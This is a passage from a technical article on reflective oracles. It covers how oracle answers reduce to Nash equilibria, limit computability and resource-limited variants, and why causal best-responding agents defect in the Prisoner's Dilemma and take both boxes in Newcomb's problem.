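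Each copy must choose 1 with the same probability as its main player, and each copy has an auxiliary player to ensure this. The copy gets a payoff of 1 if its action matches the auxiliary player's, and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary player gets a payoff of 1 if its action matches the main player's and the copy's action does not, and 0 otherwise.

Let a, c and h be the probabilities that the main, copy and auxiliary players choose 1. The auxiliary player expects a(1 − c) from choosing 1 and (1 − a)c from choosing 0. The difference is a − c. If c were greater than a, the auxiliary player would choose 0, and the copy would match it by choosing 0. But then c would be 0, which is not greater than a. If c were less than a, the same reasoning would make c equal to 1, which is not less than a. So c equals a in every equilibrium. (Fallenstein and colleagues reach the same conclusion by treating a = 0,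 a = 1 and the values in between as separate cases.)

For the liar program there is one query, (M, 1/2), and one call, so n = 1, B = 1, and the game has three players. M outputs 1 when the answer is no, so the main player's payoff for choosing 1 is 1 if the copy chooses 0, and 0 otherwise. The expected payoffs are:

| Player | Choosing 1 | Choosing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Main** | 1 − c | 1/2 |
| **Copy** | h | 1 − h |
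| **Auxiliary** | a(1 − c) | (1 − a)c |

We know that c = a. If a were below 1/2, choosing 1 would give the main player a payoff above 1/2, so a would be 1, a contradiction. If a were above 1/2, choosing 1 would give a payoff below 1/2, so a would be 0, again a contradiction. So a = c = 1/2. Since the copy randomizes, both of its actions must give it the same payoff, so h is also 1/2. This is the game's only equilibrium, and it matches our earlier result that the oracle returns yes half the time.

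The two-query version of the liar needs five players, and its main player gets a payoff of 1 for choosing 1 if both copies choose 0. The equilibrium value of a is 1 − 1/√2, the value of about 0.29 found earlier. This number is irrational even though every payoff is rational, so a computer can only approximate it in decimals.

Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can therefore find an oracle for a set of queries of this kind. The construction does not cover the mirror program, which draws its threshold digit by digit and has no fixed limit on how many queries it makes.

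### Limit computability

No program can compute a full reflective oracle. Suppose a program could calculate, for any query, the probability of a yes to within 1/3. Then we could write a liar L that calculates the probability of a yes to (L, 1/2) instead of making the query, and outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. L flips no coins and always halts, so it outputs 1 with probability either 0 or 1, and the oracle's answer to (L, 1/2) must be a certain no or a certain yes. An estimate within 1/3 is enough to tell which, and L does the opposite, so the oracle's answer is wrong, which is a contradiction. The ordinary liar causes no contradiction because it gets only a random answer from the oracle, not the probability behind it.

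The next best thing is limit computability. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces an endless series of guesses that converge to it. Leike and colleagues compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop whenever we like to take its current guess. The guess will be close to the truth if the program has run for long enough, but in general we cannot tell whether it has. Limit computability is therefore weaker than ordinary computability of a real number, where we choose the precision first and the program stops when it has reached that precision.

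The halting problem is limit computable in this sense. We guess that a program never halts, run it, and change the guess if it halts. The guess changes at most once and ends up correct, but while the program is running we don't know whether the guess is final. Conversely, a halting oracle for ordinary programs can turn any series of guesses of this kind into a definite answer, because it can determine whether a search for a later, substantially different guess would ever succeed.

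Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable, which was not obvious beforehand. Kusum explains that with oracles that always give the same answer to the same query, an optimal predictor for the hypotheses based on one oracle needs a stronger oracle, which brings in new hypotheses that require a still stronger one. Wyeth and colleagues say that the original proof seemed to involve a continuous version of such a hierarchy. The resulting probabilities seemed as if they might lie beyond every level of the arithmetic hierarchy, the standard scale for how uncomputable something is.

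Their proof describes a search over partial oracles, with all queries in a numbered list. At stage k, a partial oracle assigns each of the first k queries a probability of yes, rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. The search tests it by running every machine in those queries for at most k steps, so each test takes a finite amount of time. A run counts as producing no output if it takes longer or makes a query outside the first k, and the test sets aside a little probability to allow for the rounding. This gives lower bounds on the probabilities that each machine outputs 1 or 0. If a bound shows that one of the partial oracle's answers is wrong, the search rejects that partial oracle.

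If a partial oracle passes, the search moves on to stage k + 1, adds a query, and refines the earlier probabilities slightly. If no refinement passes, it backtracks and tries a different partial oracle. Suppose the search has answered no to the query (N, 1/2), where N runs some program T and outputs 1 if T halts. This answer passes every test while T is still running. If T halts after a million steps, the answer turns out to be wrong, and the search has to undo everything it built on that answer.

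Each stage has only finitely many partial oracles, so the search backtracks past any given stage only finitely often. Its choices for the first k queries eventually stop changing, apart from ever smaller refinements, and their limit is a reflective oracle. But no program can determine when the choices have settled, because it could then compute the oracle, which is uncomputable.

This existence proof, which Leike and colleagues call constructive, is only partly so because it still relies on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The search would fail if every branch eventually came to a dead end. To rule this out, they take a reflective oracle, which exists by Kakutani's theorem, and round its answers at each stage to get a branch that never ends.

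Wyeth and colleagues adapt the search to find step reflective oracles with any finite number of outputs, adding tests that enforce the stricter definition. According to the announcement, *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, their paper is in effect the journal version of the 2016 paper, but had not yet been peer reviewed.

Leike and colleagues use the limit computable oracle to prove that no machine can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. Such a machine would solve it with this oracle too, and a solution to the halting problem is enough to calculate this oracle's answer probabilities to any precision. We could then build the liar L again and reach the same contradiction.

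A forum comment suggests that some reflective oracles are weaker still. The post *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves that a task named by Scott Aaronson is strictly easier than the halting problem. The task is to take a program that outputs true, outputs false or never halts, and return its output if it has one and either answer if it doesn't. Any reflective oracle can do this for ordinary programs. A commenter derives the post's result from the low basis theorem, which concerns infinite searches with finitely many choices at each step, and adds that the theorem applies to reflective oracles too. If so, some reflective oracle is "low", meaning that a halting oracle for ordinary programs could also tell whether machines that use the reflective oracle halt. The commenter doesn't write out a proof for reflective oracles, but the search through partial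 oracles appears to have the form that the theorem requires.

Not every reflective oracle is limit computable, because there are uncountably many reflective oracles but only countably many programs to compute them. Wyeth and colleagues give a more specific argument. Any distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, so we can choose a distribution that no program can approximate even in the limit, and an oracle that computes it can't be limit computable either. Every distribution that an ordinary program can compute to any chosen precision is computable with every reflective oracle, but they leave open which others are, if any.

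### An oracle for programs with limited time

The search has no time limit because the oracle has to be right about machines that run for any length of time. The forum post *Resource Limited Reflective Oracles* proposes an oracle that has to be right only about machines that halt quickly.

Restricting the oracle to machines that run in polynomial time, meaning at most some fixed power of n, the size of the problem, is not enough, because machines can pass work to each other through the oracle. Let A be a program that runs for a very long time before it outputs a bit. Let E be a machine that takes a number n and simulates A for n steps. If A halts within those steps, E outputs A's result. Otherwise E asks the oracle what E outputs when given 2ⁿ, and outputs the answer. Writing 2ⁿ in binary takes only n + 1 digits, so E runs in polynomial time and the oracle has to be right about it. But starting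 from n = 10, the next simulation lasts 1,024 steps, and the one after that lasts 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, a number with 309 digits. The oracle would therefore have to give the correct output of every program that halts, however long it takes.

The post's solution is that n may not increase from one query to the next. A single limit f(n) then applies to all running times and query lengths in a chain of queries. In the simplest case, the limit is a constant C. The oracle must be right about every machine that uses it and is certain to halt within C steps, but it may answer anything about other machines. A machine can write only finitely many queries in C steps, so the oracle is a finite object, and the post describes it as explicitly computable.

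A commenter says that the post's existence proof is not rigorous but expects that it can be repaired. The game construction of Fallenstein and colleagues seems to repair it. Every machine stops after C steps and outputs 0 if it has not finished, which changes nothing for machines that halt in time. Each machine then makes at most C calls, all of them short, so the queries form a finite, closed and bounded set, and a Nash equilibrium gives the oracle.

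However, the resulting game is enormous. If C is 20, about 2.1 million strings of at most 20 bits could be queries, and the game could have up to 86 million players.

The post gives two results about what such an oracle could do. One is that any problem solvable with f(n) units of memory is solvable in time proportional to f(n), given an oracle whose limit is also proportional to f(n). Without an oracle, a computation with that much memory may take a number of steps exponential in f(n). With one, a machine does a few steps, writes the intermediate state into a query, and queries the oracle for the output of a machine that continues from there. The post compares this to a long line of people who each do a little work on a sheet of paper and pass it on. When the last machine finishes, its answer travels back along the chain.

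The other result is that a single oracle query can solve any problem that a nondeterministic machine can solve in time f(n), meaning one where the machine can check a guessed solution within that time. We replace the guess with random coin flips and query the oracle about whether the machine accepts with probability above 2 to the power −c·f(n), for a suitable constant c. The probability is above this threshold if some guess works and 0 if none does. Since it is never exactly at the threshold, the oracle's answer is always definite.

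Both results are preliminary. According to the post, its theorems came from about two hours' work. The same commenter finds the proof of the memory result unclear and asks for an upper bound on what these oracles can do, which the post does not provide.

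## How best-responding agents with an oracle come to play Nash equilibria

An agent with a reflective oracle can find the better of two actions with a single query. Fallenstein and colleagues build such an agent and show that several of them in the same world play a Nash equilibrium of the base game. The proof is short because the conditions that make an oracle reflective are almost a restatement of the conditions for a Nash equilibrium.

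### An agent inside its world

The agent's environment is also a program, the world program W. It runs with the same oracle as the agent, simulates everything that happens, and outputs a description of the outcome. The agent A is part of W. In a simple example from Fallenstein and colleagues, the agent receives $20 if A outputs 0 and $15 otherwise.

To choose well, the agent compares what would happen under each action. It does this with a modified world program W(a), in which the action a replaces A's output and everything else stays the same. Fallenstein and colleagues imagine a robot in a simulated universe, where we evaluate an action by overwriting the signal that leaves the robot's decision-making component and simulating what follows. The only formal requirement is that W(a) matches W when a is the action A actually takes. This method follows causal decision theory, which ranks actions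 by what they cause.

If the agent is unsure about its world, W first samples a hypothesis from the agent's probabilities and then simulates it. An average over runs of W therefore covers both the agent's uncertainty and chance events in the world.

A table assigns each outcome a utility, which must be a rational number between 0 and 1. We can shift and rescale a game's utilities to fit this range without changing which action is best. Let u(1) be the utility from a run of W(1), and u(0) the utility from a run of W(0). Both can vary from run to run, and the agent wants the action with the higher average utility.

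The agent could estimate the averages by running W(0) and W(1) many times. But if W contains another agent that does the same, the two programs will run each other without end.

### One query finds the better action

The agent avoids the regress with a machine called E. E runs W(1) once and W(0) once, looks up the two utilities, and flips a coin that lands heads with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

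It outputs 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The difference between the utilities is between −1 and 1, so the formula always gives a valid probability.

A single run of E gives very little evidence about which action is better. If action 1 has an expected utility of 0.51 and action 0 has 0.50, E outputs 1 with probability 0.505, and it would take tens of thousands of runs to tell this from a fair coin. The agent queries the oracle on (E, 1/2) instead of running E, and outputs the answer.

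Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this answer maximizes expected utility exactly when the oracle is reflective on the query (E, 1/2). Write U(1) and U(0) for the two expected utilities. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so E outputs 1 with probability (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2. This is above 1/2 if action 1 is better, below 1/2 if action 0 is better, and exactly 1/2 if they tie. The conditions for a reflective oracle therefore become:

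- if U(1) > U(0), the agent takes action 1 with certainty;
- if U(1) < U(0), the agent takes action 0 with certainty.

If both actions have the same expected utility, the agent may take either with any probability, as maximizing expected utility allows. Conversely, if the agent's choice maximizes expected utility, the oracle is reflective on this query.

In the dollar example, suppose $20 has utility 1 and $15 has utility 3/4. Then E outputs 1 with probability (3/4 − 1 + 1)/2 = 3/8. The oracle answers no, so the agent takes action 0 and gets $20.

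### Several agents in one world

The construction works regardless of what else is in W, so the same agent can face other agents. Suppose W contains agents A₁, …, Aₙ and the outcome depends on their outputs. Let Wᵢ(a) be the world in which a replaces agent i's output and the other agents' outputs still come from their programs. Agent i has its own utilities and its own machine Eᵢ, and it outputs the oracle's answer to (Eᵢ, 1/2).

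The code is circular. With two agents, E₁ contains the code of A₂, which refers to E₂, which contains the code of A₁, which refers to E₁. Quining lets us write such programs, and running them causes no loop because when E₁ runs A₂, A₂ makes one oracle query about E₂ and stops, without running E₂.

In the base game, player i's payoff for a combination of actions is now the expected utility of the resulting outcome. Let sᵢ be the probability that Aᵢ outputs 1. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the strategies s₁, …, sₙ form a Nash equilibrium of this game if and only if the oracle is reflective on all the queries (E₁, 1/2), …, (Eₙ, 1/2).

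The proof applies the single-agent result to each player. In a Nash equilibrium, each player gives positive probability only to actions that maximize expected utility against the others' strategies. Wᵢ(a) leaves the other agents' programs in place, so agent i's expected utilities are its payoffs against those strategies. By the single-agent result, the oracle is reflective on (Eᵢ, 1/2) if and only if agent i chooses only actions that maximize these expected utilities. The proof also uses the independence of separate oracle calls, since players in a Nash equilibrium randomize independently.

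With more than two actions, the agent compares action 0 with action 1, then the winner with action 2, and so on, so k actions take k − 1 queries. Each winner is at least as good as the action it beats, so the last winner is a best action. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each action with probability 1/3, and against an opponent who does this, all three actions are equally good. The oracle can then answer so that rock and paper each win the first comparison half the time, and scissors wins the second a third of the time, so rock and paper are each chosen with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

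Wyeth and colleagues note that the 2015 paper covers only stage games, in which each player acts once. They prove a similar result for games with many rounds. In these games, a player's strategy gives the probability of each next action after every history it might observe, and the player maximizes a discounted sum of future rewards. For each player, the rules of the game and the other players' strategies form a single environment. Given machines for these parts, an algorithm can construct a machine that estimates the probabilities of events in this environment. With a reflective oracle, all the players can then play best responses to each other. Wyeth and colleagues informally describe this equilibrium as one in which "everyone assumes everyone else is playing a best response to this strategy profile."

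### Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails. A win has utility 1 and a loss has utility 0. The first player, who wins if the coins match, plays heads with probability a, and the second player plays heads with probability b.

For the first player, heads wins with probability b and tails with probability 1 − b. E₁ therefore outputs 1 with probability (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2 = b. For the second player, heads wins with probability 1 − a and tails with probability a, so E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

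If b were above 1/2, the oracle would answer yes to (E₁, 1/2), so a would be 1. E₂ would then output 1 with probability 0, so the oracle would answer no to (E₂, 1/2) and b would be 0, a contradiction. If b were below 1/2, a would be 0 and b would have to be 1, which is also a contradiction. So b is 1/2. The second player can randomize only if 1 − a is 1/2, so a is also 1/2. Every reflective oracle therefore leads the players to the game's only Nash equilibrium.

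In this game, each player's probability of playing heads depends on the other player's payoffs. Suppose the first player still gets 1 for matching on heads, but only 1/3 for matching on tails. E₁ now outputs 1 with probability (b − (1 − b)/3 + 1)/2 = (1 + 2b)/3, which is 1/2 when b is 1/4. By the same reasoning as before, the only consistent outcome is a = 1/2 and b = 1/4. The second player now plays heads a quarter of the time instead of half, although only the first player's payoffs have changed. When a player is indifferent, the oracle must randomize its answer about that player with the probability that keeps its answer about the other player correct.

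Fallenstein and colleagues compare their result with self-ratification, a condition they take from James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. An action is self-ratifying if it still has the best consequences once the agent treats its choice of that action as evidence. If the players can predict each other and the first settles on heads, that choice is evidence that the second will play tails, so heads is no longer the best choice. Tails fails for the same reason, but flipping a fair coin is self-ratifying. A reflective oracle imposes a similar condition on all the players at once.

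### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 stands for cooperation and 0 for defection. The payoffs go up to 3, so we divide them by 3. If the opponent cooperates with probability y, the expected utility of cooperating is 2y/3 and that of defecting is (1 + 2y)/3. The difference is −1/3 for every y, so E outputs 1 with probability

(−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3.

Since this is below 1/2, the oracle answers no with certainty and the agent defects. Two agents of this kind always defect against each other, whichever reflective oracle they use, because the queried value never reaches 1/2, where the oracle could answer either way.

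E replaces the agent's action but leaves the opponent's program unchanged, so 2y/3 appears in both expected utilities and cancels. The next section covers whether this is the right way to decide.

### A coordination game with three equilibria

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) uses a coordination game called HiLo, in which both players want to make the same choice and both prefer one of the two matches:

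| | Other plays high | Other plays low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let 1 stand for high, and divide the payoffs by 2. If the second player plays high with probability b, the first player's expected utility is b for high and (1 − b)/2 for low. E₁ outputs 1 with probability (1 + 3b)/4, which is above 1/2 when b is above 1/3. By symmetry, if the first player plays high with probability a, E₂ outputs 1 with probability (1 + 3a)/4.

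If b is above 1/3, the first player plays high for certain, so the second does too. If b is below 1/3, both play low for certain. If b is exactly 1/3, the second player is randomizing, which requires that a is also 1/3. This leaves three possibilities, each with a different kind of oracle:

| Oracle's answer to both queries | Probability that each E outputs 1 | Each player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
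| Always yes | 1 | 2 |
| Yes a third of the time | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Always no | 1/4 | 1 |

All three oracles are correct about both machines. The first oracle's answer is that high is better, which is true because the other player, following the same oracle, plays high. The last oracle's answer is that low is better, which is true because the other player plays low. Under the oracle that randomizes, each player expects a lower payoff than in either of the other equilibria, because the two choices match only 5/9 of the time, and when they match, it is usually on low. But neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy, since high and low both give an expected payoff of 2/3.

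For this game, choosing an oracle amounts to choosing a Nash equilibrium. The agents' programs are the same in all three rows of the table and do not favor one equilibrium over another.

### Every Nash equilibrium comes from some oracle

HiLo's three equilibria illustrate a general result. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for any Nash equilibrium of any game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play that equilibrium. We give the proof for two actions per player. It uses the extension theorem, which lets us fix some of an oracle's answers and make it reflective on all the other queries.

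Take an equilibrium in which player i chooses action 1 with probability sᵢ. Let the world program do nothing except report the players' actions, so that the payoffs don't depend on the oracle. Now proceed as follows:

- Start with an oracle O that answers yes to each query (Eᵢ, 1/2) with probability sᵢ. Its other answers can be anything.
- Let R be the set of all queries except these n. The extension theorem gives an oracle O′ that is reflective on R and has the same answers as O to the n queries outside R.
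- With O′, agent i outputs 1 with probability sᵢ, so the agents play the chosen equilibrium.
- Because these strategies form a Nash equilibrium, the equivalence proved above implies that O′ is also reflective on the n queries outside R.

O′ is therefore reflective on every query. This depends on starting from an equilibrium. If we had fixed the answers so that one HiLo player chose high and the other low, O′ would have given wrong answers about both players.

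Together, the two directions show that reflective oracles produce exactly the Nash equilibria of a game. The first direction also proves Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium, at least for games with rational payoffs, because a reflective oracle exists and the agents' behavior with that oracle is an equilibrium. The oracle's existence depends on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving Nash's theorem, so this is not an independent proof.

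### Players as ordinary programs

Fallenstein and colleagues present their result as a foundation for classical game theory in which players no longer need special treatment, so W needs no list of them. Some programs in W choose their outputs by querying the oracle about their own E, while others may simulate the weather or follow a fixed rule. When an agent evaluates an action, E runs all these programs in the same way.

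The same agent can therefore face opponents that are not best-responding agents. If the second player in Matching Pennies is a simple program that plays heads 60% of the time, E₁ outputs 1 with probability 0.6. The oracle then answers yes, so the agent plays heads every time and wins 60% of the games. This meets Binmore's demand that a rational player be able to exploit bad play. The agent's code does not assume that its opponents are rational. If they are all agents of the same kind, the players reach a Nash equilibrium, and otherwise the agent plays a best reply to whatever they do.

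The result also bears on Binmore's claim that a machine cannot predict its opponents perfectly while taking part in the game. In Matching Pennies, the oracle lets each agent predict the other's probabilities perfectly, even though both are playing. Neither agent learns which side of the coin the other will choose, but a player in a Nash equilibrium needs to know only the probabilities.

The agents don't flip coins to choose their actions, so when they play a mixed strategy, the randomness comes from the oracle. This is an unusual answer to the old question of what mixed strategies mean. On the traditional view, a player deliberately uses a randomizing device. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes sense in Matching Pennies, where players want to hide their choices, but less sense in a coordination game, where they would rather reveal them. On the epistemic view,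 players choose definite actions, and the probabilities describe what other players believe about those choices.

An agent with a reflective oracle acts randomly, but it doesn't decide to randomize. The probability that the oracle answers yes to the agent's query is also the probability that another program would find by querying the oracle about the agent. So the same number describes both the agent's behavior and a correct belief about that behavior.

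An agent has no reason to choose the exact probabilities of a mixed equilibrium. In the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, for example, both actions give it the same expected payoff, and so does any mixture of them. The agent doesn't need a reason, because the definition of a reflective oracle supplies the probabilities. However, the theory doesn't explain why anything in the world would answer with those probabilities.

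### How much the oracle assumes

Epistemic game theory studies how players' beliefs about each other affect what they do. One of its questions is what players must know for their choices to form a Nash equilibrium. The best-known answers come from *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995). It begins with the observation that if every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows the others' strategies, then the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. This is because each player is choosing a best reply to what the others do, which is the definition of an equilibrium. The players don't have to know that the others are rational or what the others know.

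The theorem about oracles has almost the same structure, but it assumes that players have a reflective oracle instead of assuming that they know each other's strategies. Each agent maximizes expected utility, and the oracle's answer depends on the others' actual strategies. The agent doesn't have to learn those strategies, because the oracle's yes-or-no answer tells it which of its own actions is better.

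Aumann and Brandenburger also study players who choose definite actions and are uncertain about each other's choices. They call a player's beliefs about the others' actions a conjecture. With two players, Rowena and Colin, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know the other's conjecture. Any action that Colin thinks Rowena might take must be a best reply to her conjecture, because he knows her conjecture and knows that she is rational. The same holds with the players swapped, so the two conjectures are best replies to each other.

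With three or more players, two new problems arise. Two players may have different conjectures about a third, and a player may think the others' choices are correlated. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Colin chooses between left and right, and a third player, Matt, chooses between West and East. Rowena has an action that gives her a payoff of 1 if Colin and Matt choose left and West or right and East, and 0 otherwise. She believes each of these pairs has probability 1/2, so she expects a payoff of 1. But if Colin and Matt each flipped a separate coin, she would get 1 only half the time, and she would do better with her other action. So the players' beliefs about each individual do not form a Nash equilibrium, even though it is common knowledge that everyone is rational.

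Aumann and Brandenburger rule out such cases by assuming that the players' beliefs differ only because the players have different information, and that their conjectures are common knowledge. A simpler alternative they mention is to assume outright that the players agree about each other and treat the others' choices as independent. It is then enough for everyone to know the game, the conjectures and that the players are rational. Aumann and Brandenburger consider this result of limited interest because they doubt that independence is a reasonable assumption about beliefs.

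A reflective oracle builds in both of these assumptions. The players agree about each other's behavior because they all use the same oracle, and they treat the others' choices as independent because separate calls to the oracle are independent. This is why the proof for many agents is no harder than the proof for one. But the agreement and independence that epistemic game theorists have to justify are here part of the oracle's definition.

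Aumann and Brandenburger themselves call it a strong assumption that players know what others will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics ask how players could know this in a game where everyone chooses at the same time. A common reply is that history, evolution or culture can provide the knowledge, especially in coordination games. Fallenstein and colleagues instead place their agents in a world containing an oracle that gives them correct predictions.

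Best-responding agents may not reach a Nash equilibrium if they use different oracles. Suppose that in HiLo, the first player's oracle makes agents play high and the second player's makes them play low. Both oracles are reflective, since a reflective oracle only has to be right about machines that use it. The first player plays high, the second plays low, and both get 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same failure in terms of beliefs. If each player is certain of a different equilibrium, both play best replies to their beliefs, but the result is not an equilibrium.

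Matching Pennies and the Prisoner's Dilemma each have only one Nash equilibrium, so all reflective oracles give the same answers about how agents play them. Two players with different oracles would still play that equilibrium, even though each wrongly assumes the other uses the same oracle it does. In games with several equilibria, the players have to share a reflective oracle to be sure of playing an equilibrium.

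A more basic reason to doubt that the theorem gives Nash equilibrium a foundation is that it is an equivalence. Assuming that the oracle is reflective on the agents' queries is the same as assuming that the agents play a Nash equilibrium, so the theorem does not derive equilibrium from anything weaker. Aumann and Brandenburger's first observation has the same limitation, as they acknowledge that it follows directly from the definition. Fallenstein and colleagues add a proof that one oracle can meet this condition for every game at once while being right about all the other programs in the world. This shows that perfect predictors can consistently be part of the world they predict, which the diagonal arguments had put in doubt, but not that reasoning agents would arrive at such predictions by themselves.

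The choice among equilibria is also unexplained. Wyeth and colleagues object to the classical assumption that players choose a Nash equilibrium, because it is unclear why they should learn to play any particular one. In their account, the reflective oracle selects one consistent set of beliefs, which all the players know. That settles what happens with a given oracle, but the definition gives no reason why the players have that oracle and not another.

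The selection need not even follow a pattern. Suppose two pairs of agents play HiLo, and the second pair's programs contain an extra line that does nothing. The two pairs' E-machines are then different programs, so the oracle's answers about one pair don't constrain its answers about the other. By the extension theorem, some reflective oracle makes the first pair play high and get 2 each, while the second pair plays low and gets 1 each.

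## Why perfect prediction does not stop an agent from defecting

Two best-responding agents with a reflective oracle can find out each other's probability of cooperating to any precision, and both defect. The argument that leads them there has three premises:

1. The oracle is right about the opponent. If the opponent cooperates with probability y, every answer the agent gets is consistent with y.
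2. When the agent compares cooperating with defecting, the opponent's output stays the same in both cases.
3. If the opponent's output stays the same, defecting pays exactly 1 more than cooperating.

So the agent defects, even if the opponent is an exact copy of it.

The last premise follows from the payoff formula, 1 + 2y − x, where x is the agent's own probability of cooperating and y is the other player's. The gain from defecting doesn't depend on y, so an agent that predicts y perfectly defects, just as an agent that knew nothing about y would. Prediction matters in games like Matching Pennies, where the best action depends on what the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, prediction could produce cooperation only if it made y change along with x, and by the second premise it doesn't.

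That premise looks odd when the opponent is a copy. Because the game is symmetric, both players can use the same machine E to compare their actions, and both output the oracle's answer to (E, 1/2). The oracle always answers no, so both always defect. Yet E evaluates cooperation by combining the agent's hypothetical cooperation with the copy's actual defection, which gives a payoff of 0, even though this combination never occurs with any reflective oracle.

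The formal setup requires only that the modified world W(a) match the real world W when a is the action the agent actually takes, so E does not have to calculate this way. For an agent facing its copy, we could define W(a) as the world in which both output a. E would then compare a payoff of 2 with a payoff of 1. After dividing both by 3 to fit the utility scale, E would output 1 with probability (2/3 − 1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. The oracle would answer yes, both players would cooperate, and W(1) would match what happened.

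The single-agent theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues also covers this agent, since it holds for any W(a) that always halts and returns an outcome. Their Nash theorem doesn't cover it, because the proof uses a W(a) that replaces one player's output and leaves the other players' programs unchanged. They chose this W(a) to formalize causal decision theory. The second premise is therefore a choice about how to evaluate actions the agent doesn't take, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine that choice.

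### An opponent that queries the agent

One might object that if the opponent queries the agent, the opponent's output can't stay the same when the agent's action changes. For example, a mirror program cooperates with the same probability as the agent, so if the agent cooperated, surely the mirror program would too.

To evaluate cooperation, E substitutes a 1 for the agent's action and runs the mirror program, which queries the oracle about A, the agent's program. The oracle's answers depend on what A's code does when it runs, and the substitution does not change that code. If A actually defects, the mirror program therefore defects in both of E's simulations. E computes a payoff of 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the agent does defect, and the mirror program matches it.

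The same kind of agent would cooperate if the second player moved later and copied the first player's action. W(a) would then pass a to the second player, so cooperating would yield 2 and defecting would yield 1. The agent takes account of every effect of its action, but not of the opponent's response to its program.

Agents would still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the oracle's answers to separate calls could be correlated. The *MIRIx Stanford report*, a write-up of a May 2015 workshop, considers such oracles, unlike the 2015 paper. Agents with such an oracle take account of correlations among the other players' actions, but they ignore any correlation between those actions and their own because they evaluate their own actions causally.

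### Choosing an action and choosing a program

Against the mirror program, the best-responding agent gets 1, while a program that always cooperates would get 2. This is consistent with the Nash theorem, which is about choosing an action once the programs are in place. The agent's designer chooses the program itself. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes program equilibria as equilibria between the designers of agents. A designer takes the opponent's program as given, but that program's output can depend on the agent the designer writes.

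Designers can be strict causal decision theorists and still value conditional cooperation, because the opponent queries whichever program they submit. If submitting a different program changes the opponent's output, the designer's choice caused that change. The payoff is still 1 + 2y − x, but y can now depend on the submitted program. As *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) explains, equilibrium in these games has to describe what a program does for every possible opponent program, so specifying a single action is not enough.

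Moving the choice to the designers makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two best-responding agents also form a program equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each defects against every opponent, so no program can get a payoff above 1 against either, and neither designer gains by submitting a different program.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued about the second premise since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a problem he named after the physicist William Newcomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard version. An agent can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

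| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. But people who take one box usually leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000. In the late 1970s, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and separately David Lewis, observed that a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins is a Newcomb problem for each twin, with the other twin's action in place of the prediction.

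A reflective oracle makes the problem easy to write down. Let 1 mean taking only the opaque box and 0 mean taking both. The agent outputs the oracle's answer to (E, 1/2), and the predictor makes the same query in a separate call. If x is the agent's output and y is the predictor's, the payoff in dollars is

1,000(1 − x) + 1,000,000y.

A best-responding agent compares its actions with y fixed. With the payoffs divided by 1,001,000, E outputs 1 with probability 500/1001, or about 0.4995. Because this is below 1/2, even slightly, the oracle must answer no with certainty. The agent therefore takes both boxes, as the predictor foresaw, and gets $1,000.

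### The case for defecting

Causal decision theorists accept this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cooperating with a twin as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it would be good news about what the twin is doing but would not affect what the twin does.

Defenders of two-boxing usually answer the objection that one-boxers end up richer by saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, so being richer doesn't mean they chose better. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each of two twins does better by confessing, whatever the other does. If the twins are rational, they both confess and serve five years each, four more than they would if they were irrational and stayed silent.

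Some philosophers think the reply fails if the predictor is certain to be right, because the choice is then between a million dollars and a thousand. Howard Sobel disagreed, arguing that someone who takes one box is then certain to get the million but would still have done better by taking both. A reflective oracle provides this certainty when the agent's action is not random, so Sobel's argument applies unchanged.

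Causal decision theorists can also grant that being disposed to take one box earns more money. They can recommend cultivating that disposition before the predictor acts, while maintaining that taking both boxes is rational once the money is in place. The difference between designers and agents is similar. A causal designer who expects to face a mirror program would submit a program that cooperates, although a causal agent in the same game would defect.

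For a program, however, the disposition and the act are hard to separate. A program that developed a disposition to cooperate and then defected would have been a defecting program from the start, and the oracle would have predicted the defection. The causal theorist can still call the cooperating program's action irrational, but that doesn't help the designer, who has to submit one program and can't make it both disposed to cooperate and certain to defect.

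### Self-ratification

The self-ratification test, which Fallenstein and colleagues compare with their reflection condition, does not favor cooperation between copies. An action passes the test if it is still causally the best once the agent treats choosing it as evidence. Choosing to cooperate is evidence that the other copy will cooperate too, but defecting is still causally better whatever the other copy does.

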